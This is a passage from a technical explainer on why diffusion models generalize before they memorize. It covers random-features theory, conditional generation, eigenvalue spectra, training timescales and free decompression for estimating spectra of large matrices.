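A simpler formula shows why the change happens at p = n. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features*, study a version of the network that also receives a condition, such as a low-resolution image. When n and p are both much larger than d and the penalty is negligible, they find that the training loss depends on a single number ρ between 0 and 1. The same steps work without a condition, where ρ is the positive root of

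v_t² ρ² + [s_t² + v_t²(p/n − 1)] ρ − s_t² = 0.

Here v_t² and s_t² are the variances of the fixed part of a feature's remainder (the example's fingerprint) and of the part that changes with every noise draw. Kim and Lee interpret 1 − ρ as the effective fraction of training examples that the features fit. The training error is

e^(−2t)ρ / (Δ_t + e^(−2t)ρ),

and at a new point the learned score is −x/(Δ_t + e^(−2t)ρ) plus a random error from the nonlinear part of the features. When ρ = 1, the first part is the true score, −x. When ρ = 0, it is −x/Δ_t, which at t = 0.01 is about 50 times too strong. The network's best guess of the clean point is then zero, the average of the data, whatever the noisy point was. This happens because the network learns to subtract the whole noisy point and add back the training example whose fingerprint it recognizes, and a new point matches no fingerprint.

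For the ReLU function at t = 0.01, v_t² ≈ 0.086 and s_t² ≈ 0.0045, which gives these values:

| Features per example, p/n | Examples fitted, 1 − ρ | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 46% | 0.96 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.91 | 49 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.70 | 390 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.22 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.03 | 2,300 |

The test and training errors change at different values of p. The test error exceeds 1, the error of a network that always outputs zero, once p reaches about a third of n. The training error does not fall to one half until p is about 3.5 times n. So p = n is in the middle of a broad transition, and at this noise level a network with slightly fewer features than examples already estimates the score poorly.

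As t goes to zero, s_t² vanishes and the quadratic gives ρ = 1 − p/n when p is below n and ρ = 0 when p is above it. A network with p features can fit p fingerprints, so it fits a fraction p/n of the examples when p is below n, and all of them once p reaches n. The curve has a corner at p = n, which s_t² rounds off at any positive t, even with d infinite. The change is therefore a crossover, although George and colleagues' conference slides call it a phase transition.

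The part of the features that varies with the noise acts like an extra penalty on large weights, and this penalty grows with t. An explicit penalty has a similar effect. When George and colleagues increased its strength, ε, the training error at small t rose and the test error fell. The activation function (ReLU, hyperbolic tangent or sigmoid) enters the theory only through a few coefficients, such as v_t² and s_t², so changing it changes their values but not the equations.

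The matrix A has d × p entries and the training set contains d × n numbers, so at the boundary, p = n, the network has one trained weight for every number in its training data. This ratio is a poor guide for U-Nets, because the widest network Gu's team used had about 14 parameters for each pixel value it could reliably copy.

### One noise draw per example

In the second theorem, the network is trained on each example with a single draw of noise. Training is then an ordinary regression with n inputs and n targets. When p exceeds n, the network can fit all the targets, and the training error approaches zero as the penalty shrinks. The test error shows the same double descent as in random-features regression, including the peak at p = n, which a stronger penalty lowers.

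At small t, the test error with m = 1 is at least a hundred times smaller than with m = ∞, and it keeps falling as p grows beyond n. George and colleagues conclude that the model does not memorize here, despite fitting its training data. This is possible because the split of the training error holds only when the loss averages over all noise. With one draw, a training error near zero does not imply that the learned score is close to the empirical score.

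For values of m between 1 and ∞, the team ran simulations in d = 100 dimensions with p = 2,000 features. At small t, the test error rose with m when there were 200 examples, far fewer than p, and fell with m when there were 5,000. The theoretical curve for m = 1 agreed with the simulations, and the curve for m = ∞ agreed with those for m = 100, apart from small deviations at very small and very large t.

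When p is below n, more noise draws per training example help because each target is a random noise vector, and the score is the average of these vectors given the noisy point. Extra draws average out the randomness, and the network has too few features to store the examples. When p is above n, extra draws place more noisy points around each example, with targets that all point back to it. The network can fit one draw by adjusting its output near a single point, but to fit many draws it has to learn a score that points to the example from every direction, which is the empirical score.

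George and colleagues summarize this in a phase diagram with p on one axis and m on the other. The model generalizes when p < n and memorizes when p > n, and each behavior becomes stronger as m grows. Kim and Lee credit Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues with extending the theory to any finite m.

In practice, m grows with training time because engineers draw fresh noise each time the network sees an image. Gu's team trained for 40,000 passes, which gives about 40,000 draws per image. This is much closer to the m = ∞ case than to m = 1.

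### Counting copies

All these results concern the score, so George and colleagues also ran the reverse process to count copies. Their data were Gaussian, and at each noise level they used the random-features network that minimizes the loss. For each of 5,000 runs, they noised a randomly chosen training example to t = 0.1 and ran the reverse process from there to t = 10^(−5). At t = 0.1 the example keeps 90% of its amplitude and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.43. They counted a run as memorized if its distance ratio was below 1/3. The test therefore measures whether the model stays near a training example, not whether it would reach one from pure noise.

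With m = 50 and n below p, the memorized share was high. It fell as m decreased, and it was zero whenever n was above p. In high dimension, a run from the same starting point using the true score would end with a distance ratio of at least about 0.43, so it would not count as memorized under the 1/3 cut-off.

George and colleagues published an expanded version of their 2025 preprint at the AISTATS conference in May 2026. It extends the theory to data on a low-dimensional subspace and adds tests on two image datasets, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and MNIST (handwritten digits). The team trained U-Nets of two sizes on subsets of each dataset for 4,000 passes. To control m, they drew m noise vectors before training and used only those. They generated 2,000 images from each model and counted copies with a looser cut-off of 1/2.

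Copying increased as the number of images fell relative to the number of parameters and, in the overparametrized regime, as m grew. These trends agree with the theory, but two network sizes are too few to locate the boundary. The effect of m is the more distinctive evidence, since a smaller training set or a larger network would increase copying under almost any explanation.

### Data on a low-dimensional surface

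Standard Gaussian data vary equally in every direction, but images do not. The published version therefore also treats Gaussian data that lie in a D-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional space, and illustrates the case D = 0.2d. The team measures the test error separately along the subspace and perpendicular to it, and only the error along the subspace shows the change from generalization to memorization.

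The clean data are zero perpendicular to the subspace, so the noisy point's component in those directions is all noise. The true score and the empirical score both remove all of it, so a network that imitates the empirical score makes no mistake there. The perpendicular score is very large at small t, about 500 times the noisy point's perpendicular component at t = 0.001. Adding the errors inside and perpendicular to the subspace would therefore hide the change.

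George and Macris take this further in *Asymptotic Learning Curves for Diffusion Models with Random Features Score*. They generate each example as

x = σ(Mz/√D),

where z is a list of D independent standard normal numbers, M is a fixed random d × D matrix, and σ is a function that acts on each coordinate. If σ(x) = x, the data lie on a flat surface, and otherwise σ bends it. No simple formula gives the true score for a bent surface. They first compute the smallest possible error in recovering the clean data from the noisy data, using earlier results on this kind of estimation problem. From that they get the denoising loss of the true score, and the distance between the learned and true scores follows from

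loss on new data = Δ_t × (squared distance from the true score) + loss of the true score.

For a flat surface and n = 10d, the transition to memorization still occurs around p = n for any D. It is sharp at t = 0.001 and smoother at t = 0.1. Beyond p = n, how the total error changes depends on D, because imitating the empirical score improves the part of the learned score perpendicular to the surface but worsens the part along it. When D is small, most directions are perpendicular, so the total error can fall for a while as p grows. When p is much larger than n, the error along the surface dominates and the total rises again.

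George and Macris then fix p = 1,000d and find the smallest number of examples n for which the squared score error, multiplied by Δ_t², falls below a threshold. This n grows roughly in proportion to D, not d, which is plausible because memorization spoils the score in only D directions.

The advantage shrinks quickly when the surface bends. George and Macris gave σ a quadratic part that contributes 5% of the variance, and the error curves for different values of D moved closer together. This happens because, in the regime they study, the network behaves as if the quadratic part were independent random noise added to every coordinate. Such noise spreads the data across all d dimensions, and its 5% variance is not negligible at t = 0.001, where the diffusion noise has a variance of only 0.2%. They prove that the quadratic part is equivalent to noise only in a restricted case, for polynomial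 functions, and conjecture it in general.

The bent surface still has D dimensions, so the advantage is lost because of limits on what this network can learn from a number of examples proportional to d. This agrees with Mei and Montanari's point that random features at this scale capture only the linear part of a function. A network that trains its first layer might find the curved surface, and George and Macris suggest studying this in future work. Their result therefore does not show that curved structure in photographs is useless to a U-Net.

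### Generating under a condition

Kim and Lee extend the random-features theory to diffusion models that generate an image from a condition, such as a description, a sketch or a blurred photograph. They assume that every training example x_i has its own condition y_i, and that users later supply conditions that were not in the training set. The empirical score for condition y_i then points at x_i alone, as it does with the unique labels that Gu's team gave to its images. As a result, the fixed part F_t of the training error is zero, and the training loss is exactly Δ_t times the squared distance from the empirical score.

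In the data model, x has d_x coordinates and the condition y has d_y. The condition carries information about a fraction d_y/d_x of the directions in which x varies, and explains a fraction c² of the variance in each. If d_y = d_x, y is a noisy copy of x, and the task is to remove the noise. If c = 1, y gives x exactly along some directions and omits the others, which is an idealized version of super-resolution, the task of turning a small image into a larger one. The network receives x and y together, each through its own frozen random matrix.

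**More informative conditions lower the training loss at every width.** For large n and p, each direction contributes

e^(−2t)ρς / (Δ_t + e^(−2t)ρς)

to the training loss, where ς is the variance that the condition leaves unexplained. The number ρ depends on p/n, the noise level and the activation function, but not on the condition. At t = 0.01 with ρ = 0.2, a direction that the condition does not explain contributes 0.91, and one that it explains to 90% contributes 0.50. A network with an informative condition therefore reaches a given training loss with fewer features, and Kim and Lee conclude that it memorizes at a smaller width.

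This conclusion depends partly on the definition of memorization. A sharp low-resolution picture determines most of the original, so even the true score would produce something close to x_i from y_i. In the super-resolution case, the ratio of the network's training loss to that of the true score is the same however many directions the condition reveals, so a more informative condition would not increase memorization by that relative measure. Kim and Lee use the absolute loss because earlier studies of copying count a sample as a copy when it is close to the whole training image, including the parts the condition reveals. In the denoising case, a more informative condition increases memorization even by the relative measure. With the same ρ = 0.2, the network's training loss is 60% of the true score's along a direction that the condition explains to 90%, and 93% along an unexplained direction.

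Kim and Lee split the test loss for new conditions y into two errors. The first measures how well the network predicts the average x for a given y, and the second measures how well it reproduces the variation of x around that average. They computed both at t = 0.01 with n = 32d_x and a tanh activation. For informative conditions, the test loss peaks near p = n and then falls, as in ordinary regression, even though the loss averages over all noise. Only the first error keeps falling as the network widens. The second rises or levels off, and the network's predictions vary less for a given condition than those of the true denoiser. Kim and Lee call this malign generalization, although the test loss alone looks like benign overfitting. Simulations with d_x = 256 agreed with the theory.

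In the limit of infinite width, the network ignores the noisy input at new conditions and predicts x from y alone, as accurately as ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. This happens because the target for a training pair is the same clean image x_i for every draw of noise, so a network can fit the pair only by becoming insensitive to the noisy input. In the random-features model, the same matrix sets the sensitivity at training points and in the linear part of the response at new points, so the insensitivity carries over to new conditions. A more flexible network could in principle be insensitive only near its training examples.

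### Faces from low-resolution pictures

Kim and Lee tested the predictions by running the full reverse process. With random features and d_x = 64, copies of the training examples appeared at smaller widths when the condition was more informative. The samples for new conditions became more accurate on average and less varied beyond p = n, and none was a copy.

They then trained U-Nets on 32,768 grayscale CelebA faces of 32 × 32 pixels, with the condition as a second input channel. The condition was the face with added noise in one task and the face reduced to 8 × 8, 4 × 4 or 2 × 2 pixels in the other. They varied the width W from 16 to 128 channels, trained every network for 200,000 steps, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

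With an 8 × 8 condition from the training set, the samples copied the corresponding training face. With a new 8 × 8 condition, the samples were new faces that matched the condition but were nearly identical to one another. With a 2 × 2 condition, the samples were varied whether the condition was new or from the training set, and the networks copied little even at W = 128. Across the tasks, more informative conditions led to copying at smaller widths, and wider networks produced less variety. The error of the average sample peaked mildly near the width at which copying began, then decreased at larger widths.

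For new conditions, fewer than 0.2% of the samples were copies in every setting except the 2 × 2 condition with W = 128, where 1.9% were copies, compared with 4.5% for training conditions. Kim and Lee point out that a condition of only four numbers can easily lie close to one from the training set. Because copies were so rare, counting them on new conditions would miss the main failure in the 8 × 8 case. Someone who asked such a model for several possible originals of a blurred face would get almost the same face each time, and could mistake this for certainty.

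The theory describes networks at the minimum of their loss, but all the U-Nets were trained for the same 200,000 steps. Bonnaire's team found that wider U-Nets start copying training images sooner, so part of the effect of width on the CelebA faces may come from faster learning rather than greater capacity. Training the narrow networks for longer would separate the effects of learning speed and capacity.

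## What does the spectrum of the expected activation matrix determine?

A random-features network with more features than examples overfits badly if it trains to the end, so its usefulness depends on when training stops. The spectrum of the expected activation matrix U determines when the network learns each combination of features, because the learning time is inversely proportional to that combination's eigenvalue. If all the eigenvalues were about equal, the network would learn the true score and the corrections that point to individual training examples at the same time, and stopping early would not help. Bonnaire and colleagues calculated the spectrum and found two groups of eigenvalues that affect the loss, with a gap between them that widens as the training set grows.

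### From a matrix to a density of eigenvalues

A computer can list the eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_p of U for one particular network. To get a formula that holds for every large network, mathematicians work with the Stieltjes transform,

q(z) = (1/p) Σ_i 1/(λ_i − z),

where z is a complex number. Set z = λ + iε, with ε small. The imaginary part of each term is then ε/[(λ_i − λ)² + ε²], a narrow bump of area π centred on λ_i. Dividing the imaginary part of q by π therefore gives a histogram of the eigenvalues, blurred over a width of about ε. If p goes to infinity first and ε to zero afterwards, the histogram becomes the exact density of eigenvalues. An atom, a fraction f of all the eigenvalues sitting at one value λ_0, appears in q as a term f/(λ_0 − z).

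The function q does not satisfy an equation of its own, because the random matrix W enters U in two places. A second function closes the system:

r(z) = (1/p) Tr[(Wᵀ/√d)(U − zI)^(−1)(W/√d)].

It counts the eigenvalues too, but weights each one by how strongly its eigenvector overlaps with the columns of W. At z = −ε it equals, up to a factor ψ_p, the trace K that George and colleagues needed for the errors of the fully trained network. For standard Gaussian data, q and r solve two equations:

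1/r = 1/q + ψ_p μ₁² Δ_t + ψ_p μ₁² e^(−2t) / D,

ψ_p (s_t² − z) + ψ_p v_t² / D + (1 − ψ_p)/q − r/q² = 0,

with D = 1 + (ψ_p/ψ_n)(μ₁² e^(−2t) r + v_t² q).

As in the Gaussian equivalent of U, μ₁² is the weight of the linear part of each feature, v_t² is the variance of the training example's fingerprint, and s_t² is the variance of the part that changes with every noise draw. The equations depend on the training set only through D. Solving the two equations numerically for many values of λ and plotting the imaginary part of q gives the spectrum. When the variance of the data differs between directions, the equations involve a third function in addition to q and r.

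Bonnaire and colleagues derived the equations with the replica method. The transform q is a derivative of the logarithm of the determinant of U − zI, and a Gaussian integral Z over p variables equals that determinant to the power −1/2. Log Z is hard to average over the random weights, data and fingerprints, so the replica method replaces it with (Z^s − 1)/s, which approaches log Z as s goes to zero. The method computes the average of Z^s for whole numbers s, treating Z^s as s copies of the system that share the same randomness, and then extends the answer to s = 0. Physicists use this extension, but it is not a proof. For standard Gaussian data the equations do not depend on it, because a change of variables turns the four equations that George's team derived rigorously from linear pencils into these two.

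### Two groups and an atom

When n and p are both much larger than d, the equations simplify enough to solve by hand. Consider eigenvalues well below ψ_p. There r is only of order 1/ψ_p, and dropping it leaves

1/q = s_t² − z + v_t² / [1 + (p/n) v_t² q].

This is a quadratic equation for q. Where its solutions are real, q has no imaginary part and there are no eigenvalues. The solutions are complex for λ between

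s_t² + v_t² (1 − √(p/n))² and s_t² + v_t² (1 + √(p/n))².

For eigenvalues of order ψ_p, both q and r are of order 1/ψ_p. The quantity D then differs from 1 only by something of order 1/ψ_n, so n drops out, and the equations reduce to

1/q = μ*² − z + μ₁² / [1 + (p/d) μ₁² q],

where μ*² = s_t² + v_t² is the variance of the whole remainder. This has the same form as the equation for the small eigenvalues, with d in place of n and μ₁² in place of v_t². Both are versions of the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of a random matrix multiplied by its own transpose. The large eigenvalues lie between μ*² + μ₁²(√ψ_p − 1)² and μ*² + μ₁²(√ψ_p + 1)².

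The number of eigenvalues in each group depends on whether the features outnumber the examples:

- **p > n.** A fraction 1/ψ_p of the eigenvalues forms the large group and a fraction ψ_n/ψ_p the small group. All the others equal s_t² exactly.
- **n > p.** A fraction 1/ψ_p forms the large group, and all the others belong to the small group. There is no atom.

The atom at s_t² comes from vectors u that are perpendicular to the d columns of W and to the n fingerprints, the columns of Ω. Every term of U except s_t² I maps such a vector to zero, so Uu = s_t² u. Being perpendicular to all of these columns puts d + n linear conditions on the p entries of u, which leaves p − d − n independent vectors.

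For a network with d = 100, n = 3,200 and p = 6,400, the ratios are ψ_n = 32 and ψ_p = 64. With the hyperbolic tangent at t = 0.01, where v_t² ≈ 0.026 and s_t² ≈ 0.0019, the formulas give:

| Group | Number of eigenvalues | Eigenvalues | Learning time ψ_p/(Δ_t λ) | Effect on the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 18 to 30 | 110 to 180 | Training and test loss fall together |
| Small | 3,200 | 0.006 to 0.15 | 21,000 to 520,000 | Training loss falls, test loss rises |
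| Atom | 3,100 | 0.0019 | 1.7 million | None |

The 100 large eigenvalues make up under 2% of the 6,400 eigenvalues but account for 93% of their sum. This is because the features are mostly linear in the input, and there are only d = 100 independent linear functions of the input.

Bonnaire and colleagues checked the theory against the eigenvalues of single random matrices with d = 100 and p = 6,400. With n = 800 examples, the large eigenvalues ran from about 10 to about 45. The table gives a narrower range of 18 to 30 because it assumes that n is far larger than d, and here n was only eight times d. Solving the two equations for q and r without that assumption reproduced the histograms for both 800 and 3,200 examples.

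The team also tried data in which half the directions had variance 0.5 and the other half 1.5. Only the large group of eigenvalues changed, because the small group depends on the data only through the average variance per coordinate, which was still 1. In the large group, a direction of variance γ has an eigenvalue of about μ₁² ψ_p (e^(−2t)γ + Δ_t), so the network learns high-variance directions first, as linear denoisers do. However, a direction with very little variance can have an eigenvalue as small as those associated with overfitting, and the network then learns it no sooner than it learns to overfit.

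### What the network learns from each group

The eigenvalues determine how long each combination of features takes to learn. How much each combination changes the training loss depends on both its eigenvalue λ and its eigenvector u, through the factor ‖Vᵀu‖²/λ. The matrix V, which measures how the features vary with the noise, is proportional to W.

The eigenvectors of the large group lie almost entirely in the space that the d columns of W span. On that space U is close to μ₁² WWᵀ/d. If the network has learned these combinations and nothing else, its output is

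−μ₁ (Wᵀ/√d) [μ₁² WWᵀ/d]⁺ μ₁ Wx/√d = −x,

where the superscript + denotes the inverse on that space. This is the true score, and no training example appears in it. Each of the d combinations lowers the loss by about Δ_t/d, so together they take it from 1 to 1 − Δ_t = e^(−2t), which is the loss of the true score. Bonnaire and colleagues prove that the training and test losses are nearly equal at this stage, with a difference of at most order 1/√ψ_n.

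With a finite training set, the learned score does not match the true score exactly. In simulations with p = 3,200 and d = 100 at t = 0.01, the squared distance from the true score fell to a minimum of about 0.20 ψ_n^(−0.59). On this scale, a network that outputs zero has an error of 1. With 32 examples per dimension (ψ_n = 32), the minimum error is about 0.026, and halving it takes a little more than three times as much data. The team has no theory for the exponent.

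A combination in the small group consists mostly of fingerprints. If it were exactly perpendicular to W, then Vᵀu would be zero and the network would never use it. But each training example contributes to U through a single vector,

e^(−t) μ₁ W x_ν/√d + v_t Ω_ν,

which ties its linear features to its fingerprint. This tilts the small eigenvectors slightly towards the columns of W. Their overlap with V is small, but so is the eigenvalue that divides it, and there are n of them. By learning them, the network comes to add a multiple of x_ν whenever it sees fingerprint ν, and to subtract more of the noisy point than the true score would.

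At low noise, most of the available reduction in training loss comes from this group. In the example with 3,200 training points at t = 0.01, the large group lowers the training loss only from 1 to 0.98, while the theory of George and colleagues predicts a loss of about 0.76 for the fully trained network when n and p are much larger than d. On a new point, the fully trained network only subtracts too much, and its score is about 12 times too strong. So when the training curve looks almost flat after the first stage, the network has already learned everything it can from the data about the true score.

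The vectors of the atom are perpendicular to W, so Vᵀu = 0 for each such vector u. If the trained weights A start at zero, the network never puts any weight on these combinations, and they affect neither loss. If the weights started at random values, their components along these directions would decay on a timescale of ψ_p/(Δ_t s_t²), the 1.7 million in the table, and would disturb the output on new points until they decayed.

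### The two training times

The gap between the output along a combination with eigenvalue λ and its final value shrinks as exp(−2Δ_t λτ/ψ_p). Bonnaire et al. drop the factor of 2, which does not affect any scaling, and use ψ_p/(Δ_t λ) as the learning time.

The generalization time comes from the large group. Its eigenvalues average about μ₁² ψ_p, so ψ_p cancels:

τ_gen ≈ 1/(Δ_t μ₁²).

This is about 15 at t = 0.1 and about 140 at t = 0.01. It does not depend on the number of examples, because adding examples changes neither the number of linear functions nor the size of their eigenvalues.

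The memorization time comes from the small group. Bonnaire's team defines it by the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, the lower edge of the group. When p is much larger than n, the term v_t²(1 − √(p/n))² in λ_min is close to v_t² p/n, which far exceeds s_t², and

τ_mem ≈ (ψ_p/Δ_t) · n/(v_t² p) = ψ_n/(Δ_t v_t²).

This is proportional to n. A direct argument gives the same result. Each fingerprint is a list of p random numbers with variance 1, so its squared length is about p. It enters U with weight v_t²/n, because the training loss is an average over n examples, and so its eigenvalue is about v_t² p/n. A column of W has the same squared length but enters with weight μ₁²/d. The ratio of the two times is therefore

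τ_mem/τ_gen ≈ (n/d) · (μ₁²/v_t²).

For the hyperbolic tangent at low noise, this is about 13 times the number of examples per dimension. The factor of 13 is the ratio μ₁²/μ*², which measures how nearly linear the activation is. For ReLU with its mean subtracted, the ratio is only 2.7, so the window would be about a fifth as wide. For a purely linear activation, v_t² is zero and the memorization time is infinite, which agrees with the finding that a linear denoiser cannot learn the empirical score.

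Once t is small, the ratio of the two times hardly changes with the noise level, although both times grow like 1/t. Near p = n, however, the ratio also grows like 1/t, because the lower edge of the small group falls to s_t², which shrinks in proportion to t. Bonnaire and colleagues leave open whether this is related to approaching the point where the network can just fit its training set.

Once n exceeds p, the smallest eigenvalue rises again as n grows, and for n much larger than p all the small eigenvalues settle near μ*². The formula ψ_p/(Δ_t λ_min) then gives a time that no longer depends on n, but it is not a useful memorization time because p features cannot fit each of n examples individually. Some gap between training and test loss remains, but it is much smaller. This is the random-features version of the region where limited capacity, rather than early stopping, prevents overfitting.

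### How linear is the linear law?

The proportionality between τ_mem and n assumes that p is much larger than n, which the simulations did not quite achieve. Their largest training set had half as many examples as the network had features. Keeping the full lower edge, but still neglecting s_t², gives

τ_mem ≈ ψ_n / [Δ_t v_t² (1 − √(n/p))²].

The extra factor in the denominator makes the time longer than the linear law predicts, by 1.8 times when p = 16n and by 2.4 times when p = 8n. Even with a hundred features per example, the time is 23% longer than the linear law predicts. The table compares it with the time from the exact edge, including s_t², for p = 64d and the hyperbolic tangent:

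| Examples per dimension, ψ_n | (1 − √(ψ_p/ψ_n))² | Linear law, t = 0.01 | Exact edge, t = 0.01 | Linear law, t = 0.1 | Exact edge, t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 7,900 | 14,000 | 1,600 | 2,600 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 15,800 | 37,000 | 3,200 | 5,900 |
| 16 | 1 | 31,700 | 118,000 | 6,400 | 12,900 |
| 32 | 0.17 | 63,300 | 520,000 | 12,800 | 22,100 |

At t = 0.01, going from 4 to 8 examples per dimension multiplies the exact time by 2.7 instead of 2, and the discrepancy grows with every further doubling. Eight times as much data delays the end of memorization about 37-fold. At t = 0.1, the same increase delays it 8.6-fold, which is close to the linear law, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. The edge factor in the second column falls faster than 1/n, which on its own would make the time grow faster than n, but at this noise level s_t² is as large as v_t² and keeps the smallest eigenvalue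 from falling below a floor.

The smallest eigenvalue also describes the last fingerprint combinations that the network learns, and the linear law fits the typical combinations much better. When p exceeds n, the average eigenvalue of the small group is exactly s_t² + v_t² p/n. At t = 0.01, this average gives learning times of 7,900, 15,700, 31,100 and 61,100, which grow almost perfectly linearly with n. The largest eigenvalue in the group determines when the network starts to overfit, and it gives times that rise only from about 5,000 to 21,000 over the same range of n.

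In this model, with the network size fixed, overfitting begins at a time that grows more slowly than n, is half done at a time roughly proportional to n, and finishes at a time that grows faster than n.

### Simulated training curves

Bonnaire and colleagues trained the random-features network with gradient descent on the full training set, using d = 100, p = 6,400 and 4 to 32 examples per dimension. At t = 0.1, the learned score's distance from the true score fell to a minimum and later rose. The training and test losses fell together and then separated. With larger training sets, they separated later. Dividing the training time by ψ_p/(Δ_t λ_min) made the losses separate at the same point for all training set sizes.

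This supports the spectral explanation but provides little evidence for choosing between the exact edge and the linear law. At t = 0.1 the two differ by a factor that stays between 1.6 and 2.0 for all four training sets, so dividing by n would have aligned the curves nearly as well.

A stricter check varied the noise level, using p = 3,200, t = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and either 4 or 16 examples per dimension. The same rescaling aligned the gaps between test and training loss. For those two training sets at t = 0.01, the exact edge predicts times that differ by a factor of 14, not 4. The rescaling also worked for data with a standard deviation of 2 or 0.5 instead of 1. With Adam at t = 0.01, dividing the number of steps by n aligned the curves, but the theory does not cover that case because training with Adam does not follow the linear equation that gives the learning times.

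The team also mapped the gap between test and training loss over a grid of training set sizes and network widths, at τ = 1,000 and τ = 10,000. The border between the regions with and without a gap moved to larger training sets as training went on, much as the border of the copying region did for U-Nets trained on CelebA.

### What happens when the network gets wider

In both the U-Nets and the solvable random-features model, the generalization time does not depend on the training set size n, while the memorization time grows roughly in proportion to n. The ratio of the two times does not depend on network width in either case, provided that the random-features network is wide enough.

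Doubling the width of a U-Net halved both the generalization and memorization times. In the random-features model with p much larger than n, a wider network neither generalizes nor memorizes sooner, because the width cancels from both formulas. The model's output is (A/√p) times the features, and the factor 1/√p shrinks both the effect of each weight and the gradient that changes it, which exactly offsets the larger number of features. Without that factor, and with the same learning rate, both times would be proportional to 1/p. If the width of a U-Net corresponds to the number of features, this scaling would match what Bonnaire's team measured on faces. The match is only suggestive, though, because the U-Nets were not built with such a factor in mind and all their layers learn.

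When the network's width p is only a few times the training set size n, width matters even with the factor. With 8 examples per dimension, the correction 1/(1 − √(n/p))² falls from about 12 at p = 2n to 2.4 at p = 8n, while the generalization time τ_gen does not change. The window for early stopping is therefore widest, relative to τ_gen, in networks that can barely memorize.

The model does not predict the smallest training set that makes early stopping possible, because its formulas assume many examples per dimension. Setting its two timescales equal would give about one example for every 13 dimensions, which violates that assumption. The threshold for the CelebA U-Nets, about 300 images or 0.3 per dimension, also violates it.

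### Why so simple a network shows the transition

*Free Decompression with Algebraic Spectral Curves*, a 2026 paper on estimating the spectra of very large matrices, uses the random-features model as a test case. The paper justifies this choice by noting that the simplified model still shows the transitions of full diffusion models with modern architectures. It is not obvious why it does, since the network cannot learn features and, in most of the theory, is trained only on Gaussian data and never generates an image.

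*Why Diffusion Models Generalize Before They Memorize* (2025), a set of explanatory notes on the calculation, attributes the transition to three features that the model keeps, which are score matching at a fixed noise level, more parameters than necessary, and a nonlinear response to the data. Removing any one of these removes the transition. Without the nonlinearity there are no fingerprints, and the network cannot memorize at all. With fewer features than examples, the network cannot keep the fingerprints separate. Score matching matters because it pairs each example with many noise draws, all of which point back to that example. In the kernel version of the theory, Urfin and colleagues find that the small group of eigenvalues disappears if each example comes with a single draw.

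The learning times separate because the loss is an average over training examples. Every example pushes the d linear combinations in the same direction, so their learning speed does not depend on the number of examples n. Only one example pushes on each fingerprint, with weight 1/n, so fingerprints are learned more slowly as n grows. This argument does not require the first layer to learn, because random nonlinear functions of a high-dimensional point already distinguish the training examples, and the trained second layer only has to attach the right correction to each. A U-Net presumably finds better features for both common structure and individual images, but it minimizes the same kind of average, in which all n examples contribute to common structure and only one contributes to the detail around a given image.

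Gaussian data make generalization easy in this model because the true score is −x, a linear function, which is the kind random features can learn at this scale. The model therefore explains why memorization comes late more convincingly than why a real network generalizes so well before then.

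## How can that spectrum be estimated for very large models?

For a random-features network trained on Gaussian data, two equations give the whole spectrum of U, including λ_min, the edge that sets the memorization time τ_mem. Nobody has such equations for a U-Net trained on photographs, so predicting τ_mem there requires estimating λ_min numerically. The predicted time is inversely proportional to λ_min, so an estimate that is half the true value doubles the prediction.

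### The cost of small eigenvalues

A matrix for p features has p² entries, and computing all its eigenvalues takes a number of operations proportional to p³. With 64,000 features, the matrix fills about 33 gigabytes, and computing its eigenvalues took 53 hours of processor time on a desktop computer in the experiments of *Free Decompression with Algebraic Spectral Curves*. With a million features, the matrix would fill 8 terabytes, and the computation would take 23 years of processor time at the same speed.

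Standard approximations need much less computation, but they work best for large eigenvalues. One repeatedly multiplies the matrix by random vectors, and another approximates it from a few of its columns. In *Spectral Estimation with Free Decompression*, Ameli, van der Heide and colleagues (2025) point out that column sampling neglects directions with eigenvalues near zero, and methods based on multiplication deteriorate when the eigenvalues span a wide range. Both problems arise for U. With 64,000 features, 100 dimensions and t = 0.01, its large eigenvalues are around 235, more than 100,000 times the value of the atom, and the edge that sets τ_mem lies between the two.

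### From a small block to the whole matrix

Ameli, Hodgkinson, van der Heide and Mahoney developed free decompression, which works without the full matrix. It picks p_0 features at random and keeps only the rows and columns of U that belong to them, a block called a principal submatrix. Each entry U_ij depends only on features i and j, so the block is exactly the expected activation matrix of a smaller network with p_0 features and the same training data.

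The spectrum of the block differs from that of the full matrix. The large eigenvalues grow in proportion to p, for example, and the atom holds a larger share of the eigenvalues in a wider network. Free decompression calculates these changes with the R-transform, a function R defined from the Stieltjes transform q by

R(−q(z)) = z + 1/q(z).

A theorem that Nica and Speicher published in 1996 states that, under a condition on the matrix, cutting it down to a fraction α of its rows and columns replaces R(z) by R(αz). Free decompression runs this rule backwards. With κ = p/p_0, it replaces R(z) by R(κz). In terms of q, take any point ζ and let y be the value of the block's transform there. The transform of the full matrix then has the value

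q = y/κ at the point z = ζ − (κ − 1)/y.

Two results from the random-features theory confirm this rule. Near an atom at λ_0 that holds a fraction f of the eigenvalues, y is about f/(λ_0 − ζ). Substituting this gives an atom at the same λ_0 that holds a fraction 1 − (1 − f)/κ. Counting eigenvalues gives the same fraction, because the atom of U holds p − d − n of the p eigenvalues, or 1 − (d + n)/p.

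The other check uses the equation for the small eigenvalues,

1/q = s_t² − z + v_t² / [1 + (p_0/n) v_t² q].

Applying the rule turns p_0/n into κp_0/n and changes nothing else, which gives the equation for a network with κ times as many features.

### Fitting a polynomial

The rule is hard to apply to measured eigenvalues. For many points z near the spectrum, the matching ζ lies on the other side of the real axis, where the sum over eigenvalues no longer gives the right y. The program has to continue q smoothly across the axis, which can enormously amplify small errors in the data. The 2025 version of the method worked only for a spectrum that forms a single smooth group.

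The 2026 version assumes that q satisfies a polynomial equation P(z, q) = 0. The equation for the small eigenvalues is an example. Multiplied out, it becomes

(p_0/n) v_t² (s_t² − z) q² + [s_t² − z + v_t² − (p_0/n) v_t²] q − 1 = 0,

which has degree 2 in q and degree 1 in z. A polynomial is defined everywhere, including across the real axis, so the program no longer has to continue q by itself. It proceeds as follows:

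1. Compute the eigenvalues of the block, and from them the value of q at many complex points on curves around each group of eigenvalues.
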